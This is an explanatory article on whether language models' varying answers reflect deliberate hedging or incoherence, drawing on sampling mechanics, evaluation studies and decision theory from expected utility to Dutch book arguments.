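# Telling deliberate hedging from incoherence in the choices of AI models

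## Why the same AI model can give different answers to one question

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may give different answers when a user asks it the same question several times. Researchers who evaluate models usually score this as incoherence, meaning that no single set of beliefs and preferences could justify the model's choices or probabilities. But mixing choices can be useful. An investor who buys both shares and bonds is hedging, which means accepting a smaller gain in the best case so that a gain in one possible case makes up for a loss in another. A goalkeeper who dives left or right at random is hard to predict. A model's changing answers could serve similar purposes, or they could come from having no settled preference.

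Suppose an evaluator describes a patient to a model and asks it to choose between two treatments, A and B. The evaluator asks 100 times in separate conversations, and the model picks A 60 times and B 40 times. This is called stochastic choice, a term that leaves the cause open. The 100 answers give only a rough estimate of how often the model would choose A. A fair coin lands heads at least 60 times in 100 about 3 percent of the time, and the model's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent.

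A model sometimes splits almost evenly between two answers. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, put four hospital cases to six models in the spring of 2025, five times each in fresh sessions. In one case, a man with heart failure had haemoglobin just below a common threshold for transfusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet advised against transfusing him in three runs out of five, and Grok 3 advised it in three out of five. But such splits seem to be uncommon. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked twelve models about 50 clinical dilemmas, ten times each. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the cases, including many on which a panel of 25 physicians disagreed sharply.

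### Preference, credence and expected utility

To prefer A to B is to rank A above B, and so to choose A when both are available. For a language model, "prefer" describes a pattern in its choices and implies nothing about feelings. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Expected utility combines preferences and credences by averaging the values of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

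Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to treatment A curing a patient and 0.2 to it doing nothing, while treatment B is certain to bring a partial recovery. If a cure is worth 100, a partial recovery 75 and no change 0, then A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 = 80 and B has 75. A model that maximizes expected utility would choose A every time. Choosing A at random with probability 0.6, and B otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 75 = 78, which is worse than always choosing A. A 60/40 split between A and B therefore needs some further explanation under standard expected utility theory.

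Theories of choice usually start from two conditions, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) sets out before testing models against them. Completeness requires that for any two options the chooser either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A chooser who meets both conditions has a ranking of all the options.

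A model that splits 60/40 on one question can still be coherent, because an exactly indifferent chooser could give either answer each time. Incoherence appears across answers to linked questions. For example, a model might choose A over B, B over C and C over A, or give a probability of 0.7 that a patient will recover and 0.5 that the patient will not.

### Rival readings of the split

If 100 doctors had produced the 60/40 split, the obvious explanation would be that doctors differ. The economics paper *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) separates such differences between people from variation within one agent, who may not choose the same way each time, either by mistake or because they prefer to randomize. A split from a single model has at least four possible explanations.

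Suppose a model chooses A 60 times out of 100 and B 40 times. The most familiar explanation is that it ranks A above B and the 40 choices of B are mistakes. This explanation fits human choices well. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) found that people choosing between lotteries contradict themselves more often when they value the two lotteries similarly. Under this explanation, the 60/40 split suggests that the model prefers A only slightly.

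In a mixture of rankings, the model in effect draws one of several internally consistent rankings each time the question comes up and follows it, so its answers can differ without any mistake. One ranking might put survival first and favour A, while another puts comfort first and favours B. Chawla and colleagues think training could plausibly produce this, since models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values and then from the feedback of many raters.

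Deliberate randomization means letting chance decide because a mixture of options serves the chooser's aims better than any single option. For example, the same model might advise 100 hospitals about a new disease when nobody knows which treatment works. If every hospital gets the same advice, all of them may be wrong. Varying the advice avoids that outcome but gives up the chance that everyone gets the right treatment.

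Lastly, the model may have incomplete preferences, meaning that it neither prefers one treatment nor is exactly indifferent between them. Any small improvement to treatment A, such as a slightly shorter hospital stay, should lead an indifferent chooser to pick A, but it need not lead a chooser with incomplete preferences to do so. If the evaluator insists on an answer, chance, habit or the order of the options may determine it.

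More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Chawla and colleagues' statistical model combines several rankings with some probability of a coin toss, because language models facing hard ethical choices sometimes write that they are picking at random. The 60/40 count alone fits all four explanations, so telling them apart requires formal tests on many related choices.

### How a language model produces a choice

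A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely to be drawn, while raising it makes the probabilities more even.

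Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give the general formula. When a model answers with a single token and only A and B are in play, it reduces to:

probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / temperature))

where the gap is the score of A minus the score of B. A 60/40 split at temperature 1 corresponds to a gap of about 0.41. With the same gap, the share of A rises to 69 percent at temperature 0.5 and 84 percent at 0.25, and falls to 55 percent at temperature 2. So the size of the split partly reflects a setting that the evaluator or the software provider chose.

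At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, which should remove the variation, but in practice some remains. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can alter the last digits. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe whose next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 and "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny rounding difference reverses their order, and everything after that word may change too. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that the number of requests the machine processes together varies with the load on the server, and that this affects the arithmetic. Variation of this kind is not deliberate hedging, and it matters most where two options are nearly tied.

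A model's answers also depend on whether it can see its earlier ones. In the 60/40 case, each conversation starts afresh, so the model has no record of its earlier answers and cannot detect that it has recommended A too often. It can spread its advice over 100 hospitals only by leaving each answer to chance or by responding to some detail that differs between the requests. By contrast, Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, showed six models their previous choices while asking them to choose between two letters with equal probability. Five of the six switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin would switch about half the time.

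The evaluator's wording and the order of the options can alone produce a split. Foster also had models play a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice. In the version where the prizes gave no reason to favour either action, the model Gemma 4 took the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the model's choices split 50/50 between the actions even though it followed the same pattern every time. A similar effect could explain the split in the treatment case. If the evaluator lists A first in half of the 100 conversations, the model might choose A in all 50 of those and in only 10 of the others, which would also give a total of 60.

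Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models a choice between two identical investment portfolios. Nine of the models put, on average, more than 95 percent of the probability on one of the two labels. Even a preference this strong does no harm when the options are identical. But order effects also occur when the options differ, although some researchers treat them as a sign of indifference. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 sets of questions.

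In *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, Nottingham argues from this kind of sensitivity that a utility function, a single scale of value behind all of a model's choices, is the wrong tool for describing most of what models do. Nottingham borrows Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which survive reasonable changes of context and wording, and weak ones, which are averages over many trials and flip under different conditions. The conclusion may be too sweeping, since Buchanan and Foster's models ranked differing portfolios quite consistently after a correction for the position of the options. The 60/40 model might have a strong preference about some treatments and a weak one about these two.

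### First tokens and full answers

An evaluator can measure a model's choice by sampling many complete answers and counting them, as in the 60/40 case. The evaluator can also ask for a one-token reply, such as "1" or "2", and read the probabilities of the two tokens directly. Wasson and colleagues used the second method, which gives an exact figure from a single query and so avoids sampling noise. Its weakness, as they acknowledge, is that the model answers before doing any reasoning.

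*My Answer is C* (2024) found that on multiple-choice questions, first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the answers that models went on to write. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested eight ways of getting survey answers from models and checked whether each gave the same answer when the format or order of the options changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, first-token probabilities scored 0.27 for the larger models. Letting the model answer freely and then classifying its text scored 0.76. Some of the inconsistency that evaluators report therefore probably comes from how they elicit the model's choice.

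The gap has a further source in models that write out a chain of reasoning, or trace, before answering. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) states the relation between the probabilities. The chance that such a model ends up choosing A is an average over all the traces it might write:

probability of A = sum over traces of (probability of the trace × probability of A after that trace)

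The probability that a model chooses A after reasoning need not equal the probability that it chooses A without reasoning. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.9 when asked for an immediate answer, but when it reasons first, 60 percent of its traces lead firmly to A and 40 percent lead firmly to B. An evaluator who reads the first-token probabilities of the immediate answer will find a 90/10 split, while one who samples 100 answers with reasoning will find a split of about 60/40. An evaluator who reads the token probabilities at the end of a single trace will find near certainty for A or for B, depending on the trace.

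Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, measured how the probabilities of different final answers change as a model reasons. They stopped reasoning traces at intermediate points, sampled many continuations from each point and recorded the final answers. In one example, 12 was the most likely answer at first, then became less likely as 18 became more likely. Variation between full answers can thus begin early in the reasoning, well before the model gives its answer. Reasoning can also narrow the spread of answers. It did so in *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compared models' survey answers with people's, apparently because each trace commits the model to a single justification.

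### What "deliberate" means

A model's variation is deliberate if it serves a purpose, changes with the benefit of hedging, and stops when hedging has no benefit. This definition concerns behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. To test the 60/40 model, an evaluator could keep both treatments exactly as good as before but remove the reason to spread the advice, for example by stating that only one patient has the disease and that no one will learn anything from the result. Deliberate variation should then disappear, while slips between two closely ranked treatments should continue at about the same rate.

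In medicine, a model might vary its answers to reflect the range of physicians' opinions. If physicians divide 55 to 45 on a case, a model built for this would divide its answers in about the same way. Chandak and colleagues found essentially no such pattern. The average correlation between a model's variability and the physicians' disagreement was −0.005, so the variation probably did not serve this purpose.

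Foster's game partly tests whether models vary their choices for another purpose, to be unpredictable. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the matching player must choose each action half the time, however large the prize for one of them. Foster gave the models a tool that returned random numbers. Gemma 4 used it in 98 percent of decisions when the prizes were balanced but in only 7 percent once one prize was larger, although mixing actions was still the equilibrium strategy. Its use of the tool depended on its own prizes, not on the need to be unpredictable. Claude Haiku 5.5 used the tool almost every time and came close to the equilibrium frequencies. That looks more purposeful, but mixing was never worthless in this game, so the game could not show whether Haiku would stop mixing if it were.

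A claim of deliberate variation goes further than an "as if" model, which describes choices as if some process had produced them without ascribing any intention. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that economists' theories of randomization allow this interpretation, and that some later work proposed that people randomize on purpose. Chawla and colleagues claim only that AI models behave as if they had several rankings. Buchanan and Foster proved that the rule a language model uses to draw a token is mathematically identical to a standard economic model in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise. This does not show that the variation is error, because the proof holds whatever the model's token scores reflect. It would apply equally to a model whose developer had a good reason to train it to divide its answers 60/40.

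The purpose behind a model's varied answers may lie in its reasoning, its training or its instructions. Reasoning is the easiest to inspect, but a trace that mentions randomizing doesn't show that the model randomized on purpose. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies, and in every one the model worked out the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action, once writing "But since I have to pick one". Training can shape choices that involve no written reasoning. Buchanan and Foster trained a small model towards chosen attitudes to risk, and its one-token choices then matched the targets closely. Instructions are a simpler source of purpose. A hospital could tell a model to divide similar patients between two treatments. When the purpose comes from training or instructions, it belongs to the developer or the hospital, but the behavioural definition still applies. A model that kept giving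 60/40 answers after the reason for them had gone would fail that definition, even if the original reason was sensible.

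## When spreading risk or choosing at random is the better policy

Under standard expected utility theory, choosing at random never beats choosing the best single option. If an agent takes option A with probability r and option B otherwise, its expected utility is

r × (expected utility of A) + (1 − r) × (expected utility of B)

This is a weighted average of two numbers, so it cannot exceed the larger one. Because expected utility is linear in r, each extra percentage point of probability on the worse option lowers it by the same amount.

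Choosing at random can make repeated guesses much less accurate. Suppose a lamp lights up green on 70 percent of trials and red on the rest, in no particular order. A player who always predicts green is right 70 percent of the time. A player who predicts green on 70 percent of trials and red on the rest, a habit called probability matching, is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. A language model loses accuracy in the same way if it has a well-founded credence of 0.7 in an answer but gives that answer only 70 percent of the time.

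An agent that is exactly indifferent between two options loses nothing by flipping a coin. But it has no positive reason to flip one either, because every other way of choosing is equally good, as Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*. It can have a positive reason only if one of the argument's assumptions fails. The argument assumes that the agent has a credence for every relevant possibility, that those possibilities do not depend on how it chooses, and that it can remember enough to carry out any plan. Icard (2019) examines what happens when these assumptions fail in *Why Be Random?* The argument also considers only one choice at a time, and the simplest case for hedging comes from considering several choices together.

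### Several choices with one total

A farmer has two fields and can plant crop A or crop B in each. Only A grows in a wet year and only B grows in a dry year, and wet and dry years are equally likely. A field yields 50 sacks if its crop grows. The farmer's utility is the square root of the total harvest, so each extra sack adds less utility than the one before.

Planting A in both fields gives 100 sacks or none, with an expected utility of (10 + 0) / 2 = 5.00. Planting one field with each crop gives 50 sacks for certain and a utility of √50 = 7.07. If the farmer flips a separate coin for each field, the harvest is 100 sacks with probability 1/4, 50 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/4, for an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.07 = 6.04. The average harvest is 50 sacks in all three cases, and only the spread differs.

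If the farmer asks a language model about each field in a separate conversation, using identical prompts, the model can spread the risk only by choosing at random, as with the 100 hospitals. Random choice achieves exactly half of the possible gain in expected utility, because the two answers differ half the time and otherwise leave the farmer with the all-or-nothing gamble. The shortfall from an even split shrinks as the number of fields grows. With 100 fields, planting A everywhere has an expected utility of 35.4, an even split has 50, and independent coin flips have about 49.9.

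This is consistent with the linearity argument, because the best plan for the two fields is a fixed one, with A in one and B in the other. Choosing at random is a substitute for that plan when the model cannot coordinate its answers. If one prompt mentioned the north field and the other the south field, the model could use that detail to carry out the fixed plan.

The hedge works only if the same unknown fact decides both outcomes and each addition to the total matters less to someone than the one before. If the fields were in distant regions with unrelated weather, planting A in both would already give an expected utility of 6.04, and planting different crops would add nothing. If the farmer's utility were simply the number of sacks, every plan would have an expected utility of 50.

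If wet and dry years are equally likely, counting only one field, picked at random, removes the reason to vary the advice but leaves the model indifferent between the crops, so it could keep doing so without doing worse. A better test makes a wet year slightly more likely, say 55 percent. When both harvests count, planting one field of each crop is still best, scoring 7.07 against 5.50 for planting A in both. When only one field counts, A is strictly better in each field, so a model that still recommends B is no longer hedging.

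### Unknown probabilities

Randomizing can look attractive even for a single choice under ambiguity, when the probabilities are unknown, unlike in the farmer's case. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) introduced a family of examples with urns, and *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2024) uses one of this kind. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. Another holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. The experimenter will draw one ball from each urn, and a player can bet on white, green or yellow.

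Many people bet on white, but no single credence justifies that bet. Someone who prefers white to yellow must have a credence in yellow of at most 0.49. Their credence in green is then at least 0.51, so they should prefer green to white.

The bet on white does make sense under a more cautious rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility across all the probabilities the agent takes seriously. Suppose the player thinks the chance of green could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The lowest expected utility is then 0.3 for a bet on either green or yellow, while a bet on white has an expected utility of 0.49 whatever the chance of green.

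In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected that a player can do better by flipping a fair coin and betting on green if it lands heads and yellow if tails. The player then wins with heads if the ball is green and with tails if it is yellow, so the chance of winning is 50 percent whatever the urn contains, which is better than betting on white. The linearity argument fails under the cautious rule because the worst cases for green and yellow occur at different probabilities, and the coin flip averages the two bets before the player looks for the worst case.

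Raiffa meant this as a criticism of ambiguity aversion, since anyone with a coin can apparently escape the ambiguity. But whether the coin helps depends on when the player flips it. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, distinguishes flipping before the uncertain event from flipping after it. If the experimenter has already drawn the ball, its colour is fixed and the coin gives the player an even chance of winning. If the player flips first and gets heads, they enter the draw with an ordinary bet on green, whose worst-case chance of winning is 0.3. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, argue that an early flip may even do harm. In their example, a person who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing flips a coin to decide which city's temperature to bet on. The resulting bet is still ambiguous, and it now depends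 on two unknown temperatures instead of one.

This reply is odd, because before either event the chance of winning is 50 percent in both orders. The order matters only to an agent that reevaluates its position between the flip and the draw. Kuzmics and colleagues describe a further problem for such an agent. Once the coin has landed, an ambiguity-averse player would rather keep flipping, and may finally give up and bet on white. They solved this in their experiment by having a third party toss the coin after the draw and the experimenter place the resulting bet for the player. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, treats the question as partly one of belief, and shows how to infer from an agent's choices whether it thinks randomizing removes the uncertainty.

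A language model choosing between two poorly understood treatments is probably in a position that favours choosing at random, because which treatment works is usually settled, though unknown, before the random draw. A model that answers with a single token also can't redo the draw, although one that reasons at length could write down the result of an imagined coin flip and then reconsider.

Giving the agent the probabilities should end this kind of variation. A player who learns that the urn holds 55 green balls should bet on green every time. *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019) gives a more exact condition. An agent can bet on an event and win with probability q if it happens, bet against it and win with probability 1 − q if it does not, or take a mixture that wins with probability q(1 − q) in either case. An agent with a single credence never strictly prefers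 the mixture. An agent that considers every probability of the event from 0.2 to 0.4 plausible, and judges each option by its worst case, prefers the mixture whenever 1 − q lies between those two numbers. At q = 0.7, for example, the worst-case chance of winning is 0.14 for the bet on the event, 0.18 for the bet against it and 0.21 for the mixture. Other critics of ambiguity aversion try to show that it exposes an agent to a money pump, a sequence of trades that the agent accepts but that leaves it worse off.

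### More than one utility function

An agent may know the probabilities and still be unsure how much the outcomes matter. In Zollman's example, a traveller must choose between a flight that suits his family and one that suits his career. The family flight is worth 1 if only family counts and 0 if only career counts, and the reverse holds for the career flight. A coin flip between them is worth 0.5 on either view and on every compromise between the two views. A traveller who judges each option by the view least favourable to it would therefore flip the coin.

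In economics this idea goes back to Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*. Machina observed that a person's preferences can be perfectly stable and still rank a mixture of two lotteries above both of them. The person's choices would then vary although the preferences behind them did not. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, develop this into a general theory. One version is cautious expected utility, in which the agent has several utility functions for money. For each function it works out the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that would be just as good, and it values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts:

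value of a lottery = minimum over utility functions v of v⁻¹(expected value of v)

Suppose an agent takes two utility functions seriously. Under the "safety" function, each of the first 10 dollars is worth six times as much as any later dollar. Under the "sufficiency" function, each dollar above 50 is worth a fifth as much as a dollar below 50. Lottery X pays $50 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Lottery Y pays $20 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25. Under the safety function, $50 is worth 6 × 10 + 40 = 100, so X is worth 80, the same as a sure $30. The other amounts can be calculated the same way.

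| Option | Safety function | Sufficiency function | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | $30 | $40 | $30 |
| Lottery Y | $40 | $30 | $30 |
| Coin flip between X and Y | $35 | $35 | $35 |

Each lottery does badly under one of the functions, but the coin flip is tolerable under both. The agent would pay up to $5 to flip a coin instead of choosing X or Y.

This pattern is easy to confuse with a mixture of rankings, in which the agent draws one ranking at a time. A cautious agent instead considers all its utility functions on every occasion and picks the combination with the highest value under its least favourable function. The difference shows when an option is removed. Suppose the agent can also take a sure $32. With X and Y both available, it still flips the coin, which is worth $35. Without Y, it takes the $32 every time, because X alone is worth only $30. X's share of the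 choices falls from half to none, although the agent has fewer options. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that deliberate randomization of this kind must produce such reversals somewhere, unless the agent mixes only options it is indifferent between. Convincing the agent that one of the utility functions is correct should also end the variation.

The objection about flipping again applies here too. If the coin picks X, the agent goes from holding something it values at $35 to holding something it values at $30. Zollman considers this a serious problem for any theory in which an agent strictly prefers a mixture to the options in it, because the agent would prefer not to learn how the coin landed. The problem is smaller for an agent that can bind itself to the result or that acts as soon as the coin lands.

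An agent that prefers mixtures isn't necessarily cautious. Zollman discusses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows agents to give extra weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. In one of his examples, one gamble pays 2 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise, and another loses 2 with probability 0.9 and pays 10 otherwise. An agent that replaces each probability of doing better with its square root values these gambles at about 1.4 and 1.8, but values a nearly even mixture of the two at about 2.4. This agent randomizes on purpose, but it would be a mistake to call that hedging, because it does so out of a liking for risk.

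### Opponents who predict

The linearity argument assumes that how an agent chooses does not affect the facts it is uncertain about. A goalkeeper who always dives left breaks that assumption, because kickers will learn to shoot right. Matching pennies is the basic form of the game that Foster gave to models. Each player shows one side of a coin, and the matching player wins 1 if the sides agree and loses 1 if they differ. If the matching player shows heads with probability 0.75 and the opponent finds out, the opponent will show tails every time, and the matching player will lose 75 percent of the rounds. If the matching player shows heads with probability 0.5, it breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does.

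Some decision theorists object to randomizing against an opponent, because they see the opponent as another source of uncertainty. On their view, a player who thinks the opponent in rock-paper-scissors is even slightly more likely to choose rock should play paper every time. Icard accepts the calculation but doubts that players can always form the probability estimate it requires. If the opponent is good at anticipating the player's reasoning, any inclination towards an option is a sign that the opponent expects it. A player who cannot work out what to believe may reasonably choose each option with equal probability, which gives known odds whatever the opponent does.

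In the thought experiment Death in Damascus, a traveller can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city a perfect predictor expects. Choosing either city predictably is fatal. If the predictor can foresee that the traveller will flip a coin but not how it will land, flipping gives an even chance of survival. Zollman points out that the traveller's own uncertainty is not what helps, since choosing a city outright would be just as good if the predictor could not foresee the choice.

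Poker illustrates the same point. Zollman describes a simplified game from 1949 by Richard Bellman and David Blackwell, in which a bettor holds a hidden number between 0 and 1 and both players can see the opponent's number. With stakes of one dollar each and a bet of two, a bettor facing a 0.5 should bluff with half the losing numbers. The bettor could toss a coin whenever the hidden number is below 0.5, or could bluff only when it is below 0.25. The opponent cannot tell the two policies apart. A language model could likewise follow a fixed rule that depends on some detail of the prompt, and its choices would look random to an evaluator who had not noticed the detail.

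Choosing at random helps in these games only if the opponent gains by predicting the agent, can learn or guess its policy, and cannot foresee each random choice. The agent should stop randomizing once the opponent's play is fixed. For example, if the opponent shows heads 60 percent of the time regardless of what the matching player does, the matching player should show heads every round. How the agent varies its choices also matters. Foster found that most models switch too often when they can see their earlier choices. An opponent could exploit that habit in matching pennies, but the same habit would serve the farmer with two fields very well.

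### Forgetting

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must leave a highway at the second exit to get home. The exits look alike, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (a payoff of 0), the second leads home (4), and driving past both leads to a motel (1).

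If the driver always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. No fixed plan can get him home, because it would have to treat two identical-looking exits differently. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver then gets home two times in nine, but would never get home under a fixed plan.

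The driver has to randomize separately at each exit. If he flips a coin once in the bar and follows the result at both exits, he has just picked one of the two fixed plans, and the linearity argument applies again. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, for an expected-utility maximizer, randomizing separately each time can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may face the same situation twice without being able to tell the two occasions apart.

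In an older interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, the "driver" is an organization whose agents share the same interests, act at different times and follow the same instructions. This fits a language model quite well when it answers identical prompts in separate conversations. Sampling makes a fresh random draw in each conversation, as the driver needs to do at each exit.

Icard shows the benefit in a more everyday case. A motorist will meet 35 stop signs at empty intersections. Running one carries a 10 percent risk of a fine of 20, so it costs 2 on average. Stopping K times costs a total of 1.1 to the power K in wear on the car. If there were only one sign, the motorist should stop, since that costs only 1.1. Over 35 signs, the best plan is to stop at 32 and run 3, for a total cost of about 27.1, but this requires keeping count. A motorist with no memory who always stops pays 28.1.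 One who runs each sign with probability 0.1 pays about 27.4 on average, which gets most of the best plan's savings without keeping count.

Theorists disagree about a complication in the driver's story. If he plans always to continue, then when he reaches an exit he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now therefore has an expected payoff of 2, which is more than the 1 he planned for. He wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected. A similar problem arises with the random plan. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 should believe on reaching an exit that it is the first with probability 0.6. If he then chooses a new policy for this exit and any later one, his best choice is to continue with probability 1/3.

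Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver at an exit controls only what he does there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, leaving now and continuing now are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that the problem does not require this assumption, though they report that most proposed solutions lead to the same policy of exiting with probability 1/3. The assumption looks natural for a language model, since one conversation has no direct control over another. But whoever sets the model's training or instructions can, like the driver planning in the bar, choose a policy for all conversations at once.

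Memory should remove the need to choose at random. A driver with a counter passes the first exit, takes the second and gets a payoff of 4. His choices still vary, but in a fixed pattern. Icard describes an experiment by Armando Machado that shows this change in pigeons, which earned food for pecking two keys in balanced sequences. They learned to alternate when that was enough, and they also learned a pattern of two left, two right. When the ideal pattern was eight pecks long, none found it, and the pecks of almost all the birds became statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

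### Trying things out

An agent may also vary its choices to learn. Suppose a diner knows a dish worth 6 and sees a new one that is equally likely to be always worth 10 or always worth 0. If the diner will visit only once, the known dish is better, because the new one is worth 5 on average. If the diner will visit twice, it is better to try the new dish first. If it is good, the diner orders it again and the two meals are worth 20. If it is bad, the diner goes back to the known dish and the two meals are worth 6. The average total is 13, compared with 12 for ordering the known dish twice.

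The best plan involves no randomness and specifies in advance what to do after each result. Icard notes that this holds for any learning problem in which the agent has credences and can calculate far enough ahead. But the calculation quickly becomes infeasible as the number of options and rounds grows. Engineers who train AI systems by trial and error therefore often use a random rule as a shortcut, such as choosing each option with a probability proportional to its expected reward. The rule is easy to follow and keeps the system exploring.

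Medical trials are a harder case, because researchers assign patients to treatments at random even when they have time to think. An experimenter who knew every factor that might distort the result could learn more by balancing those factors deliberately than by randomizing. But randomizing guards against factors nobody has thought of, and it can reassure a regulator who might suspect the experimenter of assigning patients to suit a conclusion.

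Varying choices in order to learn makes sense only if the results arrive in time to guide later choices. There is no reason to do it on the last choice, or when nobody will see the result. A language model doesn't learn from one conversation to the next, so varying its advice to 100 hospitals helps anyone learn only if someone collects the outcomes. In that case, splitting the hospitals between the options in exact proportions would be at least as informative as choosing at random for each one.

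Random choice can also help an agent with very little memory to change its mind. Icard takes an example from work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover around 1970. An agent must guess whether a coin lands heads 99 percent or 90 percent of the time, and it can remember only its current guess. Without randomness, the best it can do is guess 99 percent until the first tails and 90 percent from then on. It is right about 68 percent of the time after 100 flips, but hardly better than chance after 500, because by then even the 99 percent coin has almost certainly landed tails at least once. If the agent instead returns to guessing 99 percent with a probability of about 3 percent after each heads, it stays right at least 77 percent of the time. An agent that could count the tails would do better still and would not need to randomize.

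## What a Dutch book proves about an agent, and what it assumes

Varied or lopsided answers can serve a purpose, so an evaluator needs a way to identify answers that no purpose could justify. The classic tool is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's stated prices but together guarantee it a loss. Suppose the model from the earlier example, with a credence of 0.7 that a patient will recover and 0.5 that the patient will not, treats both numbers as fair prices. A bookmaker sells it one ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if the patient recovers, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if the patient does not. The model spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever happens. If its credences were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from it instead, and the model would collect 90 cents and pay out $1.

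The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the possibility of a Dutch book in passing in the 1920s, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the theorem for bets of a standard form. A bet on a claim with stake S costs q × S, where q is the price per dollar of stake, and returns S if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If an agent's prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side.

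The laws are that no price is below 0, that a claim which must be true has a price of 1, and that the price of "A or B" is the price of A plus the price of B when the two cannot both be true. Other rules follow from these. For example, nobody should be more confident that a person is over 6 feet tall than that the same person is over 5 feet tall (Pettigrew, 2020, *Dutch Book Arguments*). An agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.3 in these claims would buy a $1 ticket on "over 6 feet" for 40 cents and sell one on "over 5 feet" for 30 cents. It would lose 10 cents if the person were over 6 feet tall or no taller than 5 feet, and $1.10 otherwise.

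John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. If the prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. This is because each bet has an average gain of zero when the prices are treated as probabilities. Any combination of the bets then also has an average gain of zero, so it cannot lose in every case.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* proves both results with a picture that also shows which bets the bookmaker should offer. Each possible outcome is a point, with a 1 for every true claim and a 0 for every false one. For recovery and non-recovery, the points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The prices that obey the laws of probability are exactly the weighted averages of these points, which form the straight line between them. The model's prices, (0.7, 0.5), lie off that line, and the nearest point on it is (0.6, 0.4). The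 difference, (0.1, 0.1), gives the stakes, an equal amount on each claim. For a given size of stakes, the guaranteed loss grows with the distance from the line, so researchers can use Dutch books to detect and measure inconsistency in a language model's forecasts.

### From a guaranteed loss to irrationality

An agent whose prices break the laws of probability loses nothing until it bets. It can refuse to bet, and it may never meet a bookmaker who exploits its prices. Showing that the agent is irrational therefore requires further premises about credences, prices and money.

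One premise is that a credence is a fair price, at which the agent will either buy or sell. The philosopher Brian Hedden pointed out that this assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove. With the 70-cent ticket, the model gains 30 cents if the patient recovers and loses 70 cents if not. Weighting each result by the model's credence in it gives 0.7 × 30 − 0.5 × 70 = −14 cents, so on that calculation the model should refuse the ticket. The ticket looks fair only if the model weights the loss by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 instead of by its stated credence in non-recovery, 0.5.

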